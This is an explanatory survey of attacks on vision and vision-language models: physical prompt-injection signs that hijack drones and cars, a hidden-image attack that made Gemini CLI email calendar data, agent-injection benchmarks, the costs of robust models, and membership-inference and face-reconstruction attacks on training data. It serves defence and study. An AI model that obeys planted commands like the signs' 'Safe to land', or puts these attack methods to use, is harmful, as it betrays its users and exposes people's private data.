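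In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides commands in material that a model processes. The victim is often the user.

A classifier with 40 road-sign categories can give at most 39 wrong answers for a given sign, and engineers can decide in advance what the car should do after each one. A vision-language model can produce any text. If other software turns that text into actions, an attacker can try to trigger any action the system can take.

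### Signs that give orders

Burbano and colleagues studied how reliably a sign could control a drone or car that uses such a model. Their attacker can put up a sign but can't tamper with the vehicle or its software. The attacker doesn't know the model's internals, but knows its standing instructions and can try out signs on it beforehand.

Simply writing "Proceed" on a sign often fails, so researchers designed the signs in two stages. First, another language model generated short phrases, then generated more based on which ones had worked. A search program then looked for one combination of phrase, letter colour and background colour that worked on many pictures of a scene.

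They tested the signs on three tasks. In the first, a drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, and the attacker wanted it to choose the crowded one. In the second, a drone tracking system called CloudTrack searched for a police car, and the attacker wanted it to pick a civilian car. In the third, a research driving system called DriveLM chose an action from street photographs, and the attacker wanted an unsafe one. The table shows how often the models made the attacker's choice on pictures that were not used to design the signs.

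| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

InternVL, a smaller open model, often made the attacker's choice even when no sign was present, so the signs affected it less than the last column suggests. On the pictures used to design the signs, GPT-4o's rates were 72.75 per cent for landing, 92 per cent for tracking and 81.78 per cent for driving. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* gives a lower figure for landing, 68.1 per cent.

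In the landing task, the wording mattered more than the colours, but the attack worked best when both were optimised. GPT-4o chose the wrong roof 6.3 per cent of the time with a poorly chosen phrase in optimised colours, 25.5 per cent with a better phrase in plain colours, and 72.75 per cent with both optimised. In a separate simulation, where the model's choices steered a moving drone, the drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign. When the researchers put a "Safe to land" sign on a roof covered in debris, the drone landed there in 92 per cent of runs.

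Burbano and colleagues also printed signs for a small robot car whose path was blocked by another robot. Without a sign, GPT-4o generated a command to go forward in about 4 per cent of cases. This rose to 87.8 per cent with a sign on the obstacle and 92.5 per cent with one beside it. InternVL's rate rose from 17.4 per cent without a sign to 54.3 per cent with one on the obstacle and 42.1 per cent with one beside it. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the risk of a collision but then described proceeding as safe because of the sign.

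Nobody attacked a production vehicle in this study. As with the stickers in the previous section, a real car might have other sensors and braking rules that would override the model's output.

Some of these signs contain false information rather than commands. The tracking attack put the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car, which might fool a person too. A false label could still mislead a model trained to ignore commands in images. Engineers also cannot simply stop a car from reading text, because it may have to follow a handwritten detour sign or a road worker's instructions.

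People who use camera assistants face a similar risk. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed printed commands in indoor scenes and took more than 200 photographs through Meta smart glasses. One command, next to a staircase, told the model to say that the way ahead was flat. They gave the photographs to 12 models, but did not test the glasses' own assistant. In bright pictures taken within two metres, Qwen3-VL-235B gave the dangerous answer every time, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet about 62 per cent of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash never. Across all the tasks, the attack's success rate against Qwen fell from 67 per cent at one metre to 29 per cent at two and a half. The team also tried ink that shows up only under ultraviolet light, which lets an attacker decide when the text appears.

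### A picture that sends out a calendar

The harm can go well beyond a wrong answer if the model can access private data. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes how researchers at the security company Trail of Bits used a picture to steal calendar data through Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant from Google.

The attack relied on image shrinking, which can hide one picture inside another, as an earlier section described. Common shrinking methods blend neighbouring pixels but give some more weight than others. An attacker can change the heavily weighted pixels in a dark part of a picture so that text invisible to people at full size appears in the small copy. Products shrink images in different ways, so the researchers first submitted test patterns, such as checkerboards, to work out which method each one used.

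In an image-scaling attack that Trail of Bits demonstrated on Gemini CLI, the user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, but the assistant received a smaller copy containing instructions. Gemini CLI showed no preview of that copy. The assistant was connected to Zapier, a service that links different apps, and the connection was configured to approve every action without asking the user. The assistant followed the hidden instructions and used Zapier to email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. Trail of Bits also got image-scaling attacks to work on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and several other products.

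The model read the text in the small picture correctly, so this was not a recognition error. The attack broke integrity when the assistant did what an outsider wanted, and confidentiality when the calendar left the user's control. It also harmed the privacy of anyone named in the appointments, who may never have used the assistant. One altered image therefore caused failures that separate teams might have treated as robustness, security and privacy problems.

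Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy lists evasion only under integrity, but indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy. A hidden command can attack availability by giving the model a long task to finish before it answers, or by forbidding it to use its search tool. It can attack integrity by making the model summarise a document falsely, recommend a fraudulent product or abandon the user's task for another. It can attack privacy by making an email assistant forward messages, or by making a chatbot coax personal information out of the user and pass it on. Most of the taxonomy's examples involve text on web pages or in emails, but a picture can contain the same words.

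### Why a perturbation budget doesn't fit

A small perturbation budget is a poor model of an attacker who puts up a sign, as it is of one who wears a mask. A larger budget wouldn't solve the problem, because the attack depends on what the words mean. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) define their attack as inserting meaning into a scene rather than perturbing pixels. Their printed commands succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on a camera-equipped ground vehicle, even though the attacker didn't know what the user would ask. On the landing task, Burbano and colleagues also tried a meaningless pattern, which they designed with full access to a third model, LLaVA. It succeeded 10 per cent of the time when it covered 5.5 per cent of the picture, and 40 per cent of the time when it covered 64 per cent. The comparison is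 rough because the model was different, but a short phrase seems to achieve more than a large area of optimised pixels.

A robustness test also needs a correct answer that stays the same under every allowed change. But a car should reroute for a genuine "bridge closed" sign and not for an identical one put up by a prankster. The right response depends on whether the person who put up the sign had the authority to do so, which no measure of distance between images can capture.

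Resistance to altered images may therefore be a poor predictor of resistance to injected instructions. In *DecisionRobust* (2026), a comparison of 17 models that choose between options, altered images fooled Perplexity Decider only 3.2 per cent of the time, the lowest rate among the models not used to select the attacks. Injected instructions succeeded against it 45.7 per cent of the time. Those instructions were in the text rather than the image, so the result is only indirect evidence about instructions on signs.

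### How well do current models resist?

Results from tests published in 2026 vary widely, partly because the tests define success differently. In *MMA-SafetyBench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) added forged alerts, warnings and other deceptive content to 1,083 tasks involving websites, desktops, phones, documents and video. On desktop tasks, GPT-5 chose to click the attacker's button 75 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 43 per cent. The highest rate among the nine models was 88 per cent, on video. Some of the original instructions told the models to deal with pop-ups by themselves, but more neutral instructions lowered the attacks' average success rate only from 55.2 to 50.6 per cent.

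These rates measure the clicks that models proposed, not the effects those clicks would have had. They can also understate how often a model accepted the false instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned or mishandled its task in 79 per cent of the desktop cases, often without aiming at the right spot on the screen.

*AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed attacks through to their effects on the computer. Specially designed image patches manipulated the model's output as intended in 84.5 per cent of 600 cases, but only 20.3 per cent of the attacks worked from start to finish. The gap resembles the one between fooling a car's sign detector and changing how the car drives, although a one-in-five success rate is still serious when the software under attack can delete files or send messages.

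Newer models did better in a small test reported in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each started to follow the attacker's instructions in three of 25 cases. Across both models, fake pop-ups worked in one of 30 cases, but malicious text in emails and chat messages worked in five of 20. With only 25 cases per model, the true rate for each could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

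Saban compares these results with success rates of 51 to 100 per cent for older Claude models in the original benchmark. But *VPI-Bench* (2025) also recorded much lower rates for some older systems. Claude Sonnet 3.5, controlling a whole computer rather than just a browser, completed the attacker's task in 4.4 per cent of cases on a copy of Amazon's site and in none on a copy of the BBC's. The improvement therefore depends on the older system chosen for comparison.

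An attacker who can try several wordings also has a better chance than a single-attempt test suggests. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels* (2026) found that models followed commands in images less often than the same commands in ordinary text. For one type of command, attacks on a Qwen model succeeded less often through images than through text, by 37 percentage points with one attempt but only 3 points with eight. GPT-5-nano remained harder to attack through images at every number of attempts tested. *Render Before Reading* (2026) proposes using this difference as a defence by turning untrusted text into an image before the model sees it. The Qwen result suggests that for some models this would only slow an attacker down.

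Developers report rapid progress against prompt injection in general. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on one attempt and 78.6 per cent within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1 per cent. The Decoder reports that attacks on the later Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios and, in a broader test, succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time after 15 attempts. These figures come from different tests and don't separate image attacks from other kinds. The image tests described above used models that their developers have since replaced, so the results probably overstate how easily a picture would hijack the best current agents.

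### Protections outside the model

Even a 2 per cent failure rate matters if an assistant handles thousands of untrusted pictures. Vassilev and colleagues note that no current defence stops every attack, and suggest that designers assume some injections will succeed and limit what a hijacked model can do.

Limiting permissions is one way to do this. The calendar theft required access to private data and a way to send it out. An assistant that can read a calendar but can't contact anyone is much safer, provided it also can't load arbitrary web addresses. Otherwise, an attacker can get the data out by having the assistant load an address that contains it.

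Trail of Bits recommends requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can start a sensitive action. The confirmation request has to come from ordinary software that shows the real action and recipient, because a hijacked model could describe them falsely. Such requests also have to be rare enough that people read them. The company also recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. Where shrinking is unavoidable, it recommends showing users the image the model will receive. A preview would have exposed the hidden text in the calendar attack, but it doesn't help when nobody looks at the images, as in an automated mailroom.

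Designers can also separate data from instructions by using two models with different permissions. Suppose a company wants an assistant to pay expenses from photographs of receipts. One model reads each receipt but has no tools, and ordinary software accepts only three values from it: a date, an amount and a shop name from a list. A second model, which can prepare payments, receives those values but never sees the picture. A command on the receipt can still produce a false amount, but it can't make the assistant email the company's accounts to a stranger. This makes the first model more like a classifier, whose wrong answers the designers can anticipate and check.

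Another layer of defence is a filter like the one Li and colleagues built, which finds text in a picture, uses a language model to rate how likely each piece is to be a malicious command, and blurs the suspicious pieces. It cut Qwen's rate of dangerous answers about the stairs from 100 to 15 per cent, and Claude Sonnet's from 62 to 23. They describe it as a prototype, and an attacker who knows about the filter could look for wording that it rates as harmless.

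A moving vehicle often can't wait for a person to confirm an action. Burbano and colleagues argue that it should judge whether an instruction suits its surroundings and task. Part of that check can run outside the language model. If a separate distance sensor can stop the robot car whenever something blocks its path, the car won't drive into the obstacle even if a sign reading "PROCEED ONWARD" fools the model.

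## When is a robust model worth its cost?

Extra sensors, confirmation requests and limits on failed attempts all leave the vision model unchanged. An operator can also replace the model with an adversarially trained one, but the replacement will usually make more mistakes on ordinary images. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how many more mistakes the new model makes, how often attacks occur and how much damage each one does.

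### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy and robust accuracy, but seldom the accuracy of an ordinary model of the same design. A reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84 per cent can't tell whether making the model robust lowered accuracy by two points or ten. In July 2026 Bunzel calculated the difference for the models on the RobustBench leaderboard, comparing each one with an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture and with the best ordinary model on record.

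| Test set and budget | Mean loss against matched architecture | Same, exact matches only | Mean loss against best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 7.59 points | 7.92 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 3.50 | 4.04 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 17.47 | 13.96 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 8.52 | 8.52 | 17.88 |

On ImageNet, the average robust model classified 73.12 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and its matched ordinary model would score about 81.64 per cent. Switching from the ordinary model to the robust one would therefore raise the error rate on unaltered images from about 18 to 27 per cent, an increase of nearly half.

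For 94 models, Bunzel found no published score for an ordinary model of the same design and used a related design instead, so those matches are approximate. This matters most on CIFAR-100, where only ten of the 38 models have an exact match and the loss among those ten is 14 points rather than 17.5. The ImageNet matches are all exact, but some of the ordinary scores come from an older training recipe. A better one exists, so the loss may be larger for an operator choosing a model today.

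The averages also mix old models with new ones. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 had a mean clean accuracy of 62.56 per cent, compared with 77.35 per cent for those from 2024. Individual results on ImageNet ranged from 20.5 points below their matched models to 0.4 points above.

### The break-even attack rate

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should not take on the cost of a robust model yet. They use "security" for the whole process of maintaining, checking and deploying a model so that people can rely on it, and "robustness" for the particular mechanisms that counter adversarial attacks on the model and have their own cost. A company can therefore improve its security without adopting a robust model.

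Their cost model compares the average cost of errors per prediction under each choice. It uses five quantities:

- A is the ordinary model's accuracy.
- z is the accuracy lost by switching to the robust model, whose accuracy is A − z.
- p is the share of all predictions that are attacks.
- c_n is the cost of an ordinary error.
- c_a is the cost of an error caused by an attacker.

Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. They also assume that attacks have no special effect on the robust model, which gets attacked images wrong only as often as any others. The costs per prediction are then

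ordinary model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a·p

robust model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a·p(1 − A + z).

Setting the two equal and cancelling the terms they share gives

c_a·p(A − z) = c_n(1 − p)z.

The left side is the cost of attacks that the robust model avoids, and the right side is the cost of its extra mistakes on everything else. If both kinds of error cost the same, this reduces to pA = z. Raff and colleagues give the example of a model with 95 per cent accuracy and a 1 per cent attack rate. A robust model can lose up to 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points, so it must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate to be worth having.

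Their equation implies that a robust model helps most when the ordinary model is most accurate, although they write the opposite. For a fixed loss z, a higher A means the robust model prevents more errors per attack, so a lower attack rate is enough to justify it.

The robust model must also save enough to cover its extra training cost. Let D be the model's extra cost divided by the number of predictions it will make. If all errors cost the same amount, c, switching saves money only if c(pA − z) is greater than D. Suppose the robust model in the example were 94.5 per cent accurate. It would prevent 0.45 errors per 100 predictions, so at $1 an error it would need 100 million predictions to recover $450,000.

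Estimates of the extra computation differ widely. Raff and colleagues estimate that a robust model takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues, who trained the billion-parameter robust model described earlier, cite 3 to 30 times. For a model that costs $100,000 to train, the lower range would add $200,000 to $2.9 million, and the higher range at least $9.9 million. An operator who can download a suitable robust model avoids most of this expense.

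### Applying the model to ImageNet

The two costs matter only through their ratio. If k is c_a divided by c_n, the break-even attack rate is

p = z / (z + k(A − z)).

For the average robust model on ImageNet, z is 0.0852 and A − z is 0.7312. If adversarial and ordinary errors are equally harmful, p is 0.0852/0.8164, so more than about 10.4 per cent of all predictions would have to be on attacked inputs for the robust model to be worthwhile. Few operators are attacked that often. But if an adversarial error is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, p is 0.0852/73.2052, and the threshold falls to about 0.12 per cent.

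These figures are too favourable to the robust model, which in AutoAttack tests got only 46.69 per cent of attacked images right, not 73.12. Writing R for robust accuracy, the robust model's cost from attacks becomes c_a·p(1 − R), and the break-even condition becomes

c_a·p·R = c_n(1 − p)z, or p = z / (z + kR).

The thresholds rise to 0.0852/0.5521, or about 15.4 per cent, with equal costs and 0.0852/46.7752, or about 0.18 per cent, when k is 100.

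The loss in clean accuracy also depends on which models are compared. The average robust model is 17.88 points below the best ordinary model, but Wang and colleagues' robust model is only 7.1 points below it.

| Robust model | Ordinary alternative | Accuracy under attack | Break-even, equal costs | Break-even, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Same architecture | 73.12% (optimistic) | 10.4% | 0.12% |
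| Average | Same architecture | 46.69% (measured) | 15.4% | 0.18% |
| Average | Best on record | 46.69% | 27.7% | 0.38% |
| Wang and colleagues' | Best on record | 71.0% | 9.1% | 0.10% |

In the table, the threshold varies far more with the cost ratio than with the choice of model, so a company using the calculation should first estimate how much a successful attack would cost it.

### Which attacks call for a robust model?

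Raff and colleagues estimate these quantities for three kinds of attack and three levels of access. The levels are white-box, grey-box (where the attacker knows some details of the model) and black-box. "Inversion" in their table covers attempts to recover training data or copy the model.

| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
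| Inversion and model stealing | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

An attack is "unrealistic" if it is unlikely unless the company is negligent, and "impractical" if the attacker would need too much information. There are good defences against "solvable" attacks that don't involve a robust model. A robust model is an important defence only against "realistic" attacks.

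Raff and colleagues rate white-box attacks as impractical mainly because someone with that much access usually has an easier option. An attacker who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to fool a diagnostic model could change the patient's record instead. Gilmer and colleagues similarly argued that an attacker could knock over a stop sign instead of altering it to fool a model. For poisoning, Raff and colleagues cite evaluations in which it often failed even under conditions that favoured the attacker. They think stealing a model makes little commercial sense, because the copy is no better than the original and the thief might as well build a new one. This overlooks thieves who want a copy to practise attacks on.

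An attacker may need only query access to evade a model. But in one grey-box study that Raff and colleagues cite, at most 33 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 100 per cent in the white-box case. If most attacks on the ordinary model would fail anyway, a robust model has fewer successful attacks to prevent, so the break-even rate is higher than the figures in the previous table.

The entries are the authors' judgements about an average company, not measurements. The authors also sort some real cases loosely. For example, they classify a patterned hat that defeats face recognition as poisoning, although the hat changes only what the camera sees.

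### Cheaper defences and the exceptions

Most of their advice is about reducing p by other means. To counter poisoning, they recommend digitally signing each training image together with its label, as described earlier. An attacker would then have to alter images before anyone labels them or get a job as a labeller. Having several people label each image makes the second route harder. To guard against theft, a company can keep its original data offline and use a subtly marked copy day to day, which may help it recognise the data if they turn up elsewhere.

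To make evasion harder, Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card or a security key before anyone can query the model. They also suggest adding hand-written rules and retraining the model every quarter, so that an attack designed for the old version may stop working. For the Chinese tax fraud described earlier, they recommend fingerprints or, better, in-person registration and a cryptographic key. These measures have drawbacks too, mostly inconvenience to honest users.

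Raff and colleagues do recommend robust models in two situations. The first is a product that attackers can buy and study at home. For example, researchers extracted a list of trusted text from Cylance's antivirus program, added some of that text to malicious files, and found that the program then accepted the files. Raff and colleagues see robust machine learning as one of the few workable remedies in this situation. The same reasoning applies to a face-matching model inside a phone app. The second situation is a model that has already leaked, as could have happened through Clearview AI's badly configured server. Both are white-box cases, which the table lists as impractical for an average company.

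Governments, banks and companies that supply models to others should also give robustness priority, in their view, because these organisations attract capable attackers or pass their models' weaknesses on to customers. They want other companies to include robustness in their long-term plans too. As ordinary security improves, they expect attacks on the model to become the easiest ones left.

### Can an operator know the attack rate?

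The calculation requires a value for p, which few operators have. Raff and colleagues recommend having people carefully relabel a random sample of images and comparing their labels with the model's. Since every successful attack is an error, the error rate in the sample gives an upper bound on the rate of successful attacks. But for an ordinary ImageNet model that bound is about 18 per cent, which is too high to show whether p exceeds 0.18 per cent.

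A tighter limit requires auditors who can tell attacks from ordinary mistakes. If they could, checking about 1,640 random predictions and finding no attack would give 95 per cent confidence that p was below 0.18 per cent. But changes of 4/255 are hard to see, and a sample from a month with few attacks is a poor guide to p after a criminal group discovers the product.

An operator can use an upper limit on p instead of an estimate, as *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) does to derive guarantees for system accuracy. If attacks make up at most 1 per cent of predictions, the average robust ImageNet model gets at least 72.9 per cent of all predictions right. The matched ordinary model gets at least 80.8 per cent right, even if every attack on it succeeds. This comparison favours the ordinary model, but it counts all errors equally.

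The attack rate also depends on the defence. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) analyses a game about language-model systems in which the defender invests first and the attacker then decides how hard to search for a weakness. It calculates the smallest investment that makes an attack not worth the effort. Such deterrence would strengthen the case for a robust model. If attackers gave up entirely once the operator installed one, R in the formula would in effect be 100 per cent, and the threshold at k = 100 would fall from 0.18 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. An operator who later saw no attacks might conclude that the robust model was a waste of money, remove it, and bring the attackers back.

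*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026), a theoretical study of cybersecurity, shows that attackers sometimes respond to a defender's early investment by investing more themselves, because there is now more defence to wear down. Their effort falls only once the defence is strong enough. Neither study measured attacks on cameras, but both show why last year's attack rate may not apply after a change of vision model.

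### Rare disasters and attacks outside the budget

Even if attacks are very rare, a robust model can be worth its cost when a single successful attack is expensive enough. At one attack per million predictions, the average ImageNet figures imply that an adversarial error must cost about 180,000 times as much as an ordinary one. If an ordinary error at a door wastes ten cents' worth of an employee's time, the threshold is about $18,000 per intrusion. An intrusion at a laboratory or a data centre could easily cost more. The calculation also treats a rare ruinous loss as equivalent to many small ones with the same total, although a company may survive only the small ones.

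However, high stakes alone don't justify a robust model. In a car, an ordinary failure to detect a pedestrian can be as deadly as one an attacker causes, so k may be close to one. A robust model that makes more ordinary errors could then cause more deaths than it prevents.

The value of R, 46.69 per cent, applies only to changes within 4/255, not to masks, injected video or signs with written commands. If a robust model does no better than an ordinary one against the attacks an operator faces, no attack rate can justify it. The operator should therefore count in p only the attacks that the robust model might stop.

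### Does the field need more defence research?

The break-even rate would fall if researchers found cheaper defences. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that the field gives researchers too little incentive to work on defences. Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy and found 644 about attacks and 518 about defences. The imbalance was greatest among papers from computer-vision conferences. Attack papers outnumbered defence papers by 4.6 to one at CVPR, one of the largest of these conferences, and by 17 to one at ECCV.

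Zhang's explanation is that an attack paper has to show only one failure, while a defence has to withstand every attack reviewers can think of, without making the model much slower or less accurate. Later attacks also often break published defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that Tramèr and co-workers tested 13 defences published between 2018 and 2020 and broke all of them.

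The overall count depends heavily on the choice of reviews. One review of black-box attacks cited 172 attack papers and five defence papers, while another on certified robustness cited 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Still, 11 of the 16 reviews cited more attacks than defences. An unequal count isn't necessarily a fault, since researchers have to understand how systems fail before they can protect them. Zhang accepts this argument for new areas but finds it less convincing for adversarial examples, which researchers have studied for more than a decade.

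Others might reply that there are enough papers on defences but too few defences that companies can use. Defences often go unused because they slow a system down, reduce its accuracy or need changes to its hardware. *The Last Line of Defense* (2025), a review of defences against backdoors, found that many require clean training data, which a company that downloads a finished model doesn't have. Staffing is another obstacle. Raff and colleagues note that only six of the 28 companies in Kumar and co-workers' survey were ready to assign people to building robust models. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that concern about adversarial attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning, though they surveyed only 12 professionals.

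Zhang concedes that getting defences into use may be part of the problem, but says that protections companies develop in private don't add to public knowledge. The two positions are compatible, and the break-even formula suggests that operators would benefit most from research into defences that lose less clean accuracy. For the average ImageNet model at k = 100, halving that loss would lower the threshold from 0.18 to 0.09 per cent with no change in robust accuracy, whereas raising robust accuracy from 46.69 to 71 per cent with no change in clean accuracy would lower it only to 0.12 per cent.

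## What can a vision model reveal about the people in its training images?

The break-even formula in the previous section counts only the operator's losses. Membership inference and reconstruction, the attacks on training data introduced in the first section, can also harm the people whose photographs, X-rays or eye scans were used to train the model. These attacks don't require the model to misclassify anything, so robust accuracy doesn't measure this risk.

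### Membership inference as a game

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines membership inference as a game between a challenger and an attacker. The challenger trains a model on images drawn at random from a larger population, then tosses a coin. On heads, the challenger picks an image from the training set, and on tails, a new image from the same population. The attacker receives the image with its correct label, queries the model and guesses whether the image was in the training set. The attacker may also draw other images from the population.

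Training lowers a model's loss on its training images, so the simplest attack classifies an image as a member of the training set whenever the loss is below a threshold. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, this attack was right about 60 per cent of the time. But of the 1 per cent of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rates as most likely to be members, only 48 per cent were members. Some images are so easy to classify that a model has a low loss on them whether or not it was trained on them.

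Average accuracy can therefore hide an attack that exposes a few people. Suppose one attack is always right about a known 0.1 per cent of people and no better than a coin toss for everyone else, while another is right 50.05 per cent of the time about everybody. Both average 50.05 per cent accuracy, but only the first exposes anyone.

Carlini and colleagues instead report the true-positive rate, the share of members that the attack correctly flags, at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members flagged by mistake, and it has to be low because non-members usually far outnumber members. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 of a region's 100,000 patients. An attack with a true-positive rate of 8.4 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would flag 84 members and 99 non-members. At a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, it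 would flag 9,900 non-members, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right even if it flagged every member.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, allows for the difficulty of each image. It works as follows:

1. Train many "shadow" models that imitate the target model, using random sets of images from the same population. Half of them see the image in question during training and half don't.
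2. Ask each shadow model for the probability p that it gives to the image's correct label, and convert it to φ = log(p/(1 − p)). Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, but the converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the values from the models that saw the image, and another to the values from the models that didn't.
4. Query the target model, convert its answer in the same way, and divide the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second.
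5. Guess "member" if this ratio is above a threshold chosen for a low false-positive rate.

Suppose the target model gives an image's correct label a probability of 99.5 per cent, so φ is about 5.3. If φ averages 6 for shadow models trained on the image and 2 for those that weren't, each with a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is about 176, which is strong evidence of membership. For an easier image, the two averages might be 6 and 5.5. The ratio would then be about 0.8, so the same probability of 99.5 per cent would reveal almost nothing about membership.

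In the 2021 tests, with 256 shadow models and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, LiRA had a true-positive rate of 8.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 27.6 per cent on CIFAR-100. The best earlier attacks reached 2.2 and 7.4 per cent, and the simple loss attack identified almost none of the training images. One shadow model took six minutes to train, so an attacker could train all 256 in about 26 hours. A version that needs less computation was only slightly less effective. It uses only models that weren't trained on the target image, so the attacker can train them before choosing a target.

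Images unlike the rest of the training set tend to be the easiest to identify as training images, because each has a large effect on the model. A patient with an unusual condition may therefore face a greater privacy risk than the average across all patients suggests.

### When is membership sensitive?

Nobody is harmed if an attacker learns that a picture of a ship was in CIFAR-10. Membership in the rare-disease study mentioned in the first section would suggest a diagnosis, but membership in other medical sets reveals less. EyePACS, a set of retinal images that researchers use to train models to detect eye damage from diabetes, includes both healthy and diseased eyes. Membership therefore suggests that someone had an eye examination, but doesn't reveal what the doctor found.

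The attacker in the game already has the image, which limits the harm further. Someone who holds a patient's chest X-ray may see the illness directly. Membership inference matters more if the attacker doesn't know the image's history. For example, an insurer might hold a customer's X-ray and learn from a published model that the customer had taken part in a cancer-drug trial.

People in the pictures can also use the attack, for instance to find out whether a company trained on their photographs without permission. Dataset inference, a related method, combines weak evidence from many images to test whether a model trained on a whole collection. It needs comparison images that resemble the collection but were not used to train the model, because otherwise a difference in style can look like evidence of training.

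Newer image generators can be much easier to attack than classifiers. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) studied generators that build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. The attack compared the probability each model assigned to an image with and without its class label. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, its true-positive rate was 94.57 per cent on the largest model, which has 2.1 billion parameters, and 3.05 per cent on a version with 310 million. Dataset inference on the largest model needed four images.

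The best result against diffusion models, the more established kind of generator, was 6.38 per cent. The two figures come from different attacks, each designed for one kind of model. But when Kowalczuk and colleagues ran the same simple attack on both kinds, it did better than guessing only on the piece-by-piece generators.

Researchers have also adapted membership inference to medical image diffusion models and vision-language models. Some medical images are harder for a model to reproduce than others, which can mislead an attacker. *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models* (2025) corrects for this by comparing only certain levels of detail. Attacks on vision-language models include those in *Image Corruption-Inspired Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) and *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack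 against Vision-Language Models via Cross-modal Semantic Alignment* (2026).

### Recovering faces from models and templates

Model inversion starts from a label rather than a picture. Suppose a face classifier has one label for each employee. An attacker can start with a blank image and repeatedly change its pixels to raise the probability of "Alice", much like PGD without a perturbation budget. The result shows what the model associates with Alice. The same attack on the label "horse" would produce a generic horse, because that class contains many animals. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) traces such attacks on face recognition to work by Fredrikson and co-workers.

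Most modern face-recognition systems turn each face into a template and compare it with stored ones, rather than choosing from a fixed list of names, so attackers now usually try to reconstruct a face from a stolen template. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) assumes that the attacker has such a template and can also submit pictures to the recognition model and see the templates it produces. The attacker collects public or synthetic faces, gets a template for each, and trains a second network to turn templates back into faces. The attacker then runs that network on the stolen template. This doesn't require access to the recognition model's internals or its training images.

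Restoring images from face templates is an old idea. *GMoE-FTI* (2026), which presents a new method, cites an early paper on it by Adler. According to *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems*, the latest methods produce photorealistic faces that reliably pass face-verification tests, and part of a template can be enough. Passing means that a recognition system accepts the face as the same person, but the hair, lighting or background may differ from the original photograph.

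An attacker could use a reconstructed face to get past the system that stored the template, or another system where the same person is registered. The person can't change their face after a leak, as they could a password. Deleting photographs and keeping only templates therefore gives less protection than it may seem. *DiffMI* (2025) notes that templates are often left unencrypted because people assume they are anonymous.

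### Near-copies from image generators

A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to its training images. To create a picture, it starts with pure noise and removes it in many steps, usually guided by a written prompt. Some researchers had hoped that hospitals could protect patients by sharing synthetic images from these models instead of real ones. In 2023, *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* showed that the models sometimes reproduce their training images almost exactly.

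Their main target was Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on 160 million images. They took the captions of the 350,000 training images with the most near-duplicates and generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all. Different random noise should produce different pictures, so if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they suspected that the model had memorised an image and compared those pictures with the training set.

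The researchers found 94 near-copies with a strict measure of distance, and 109 after also checking by eye. That is about one per 3,200 captions, even though they had chosen the images most likely to be memorised. Most of the copied images appeared at least 100 times in the training data. A recognisable person was the main subject of 58 per cent of the extracted images. The count leaves out new but recognisable pictures of real people, which can also harm their privacy.

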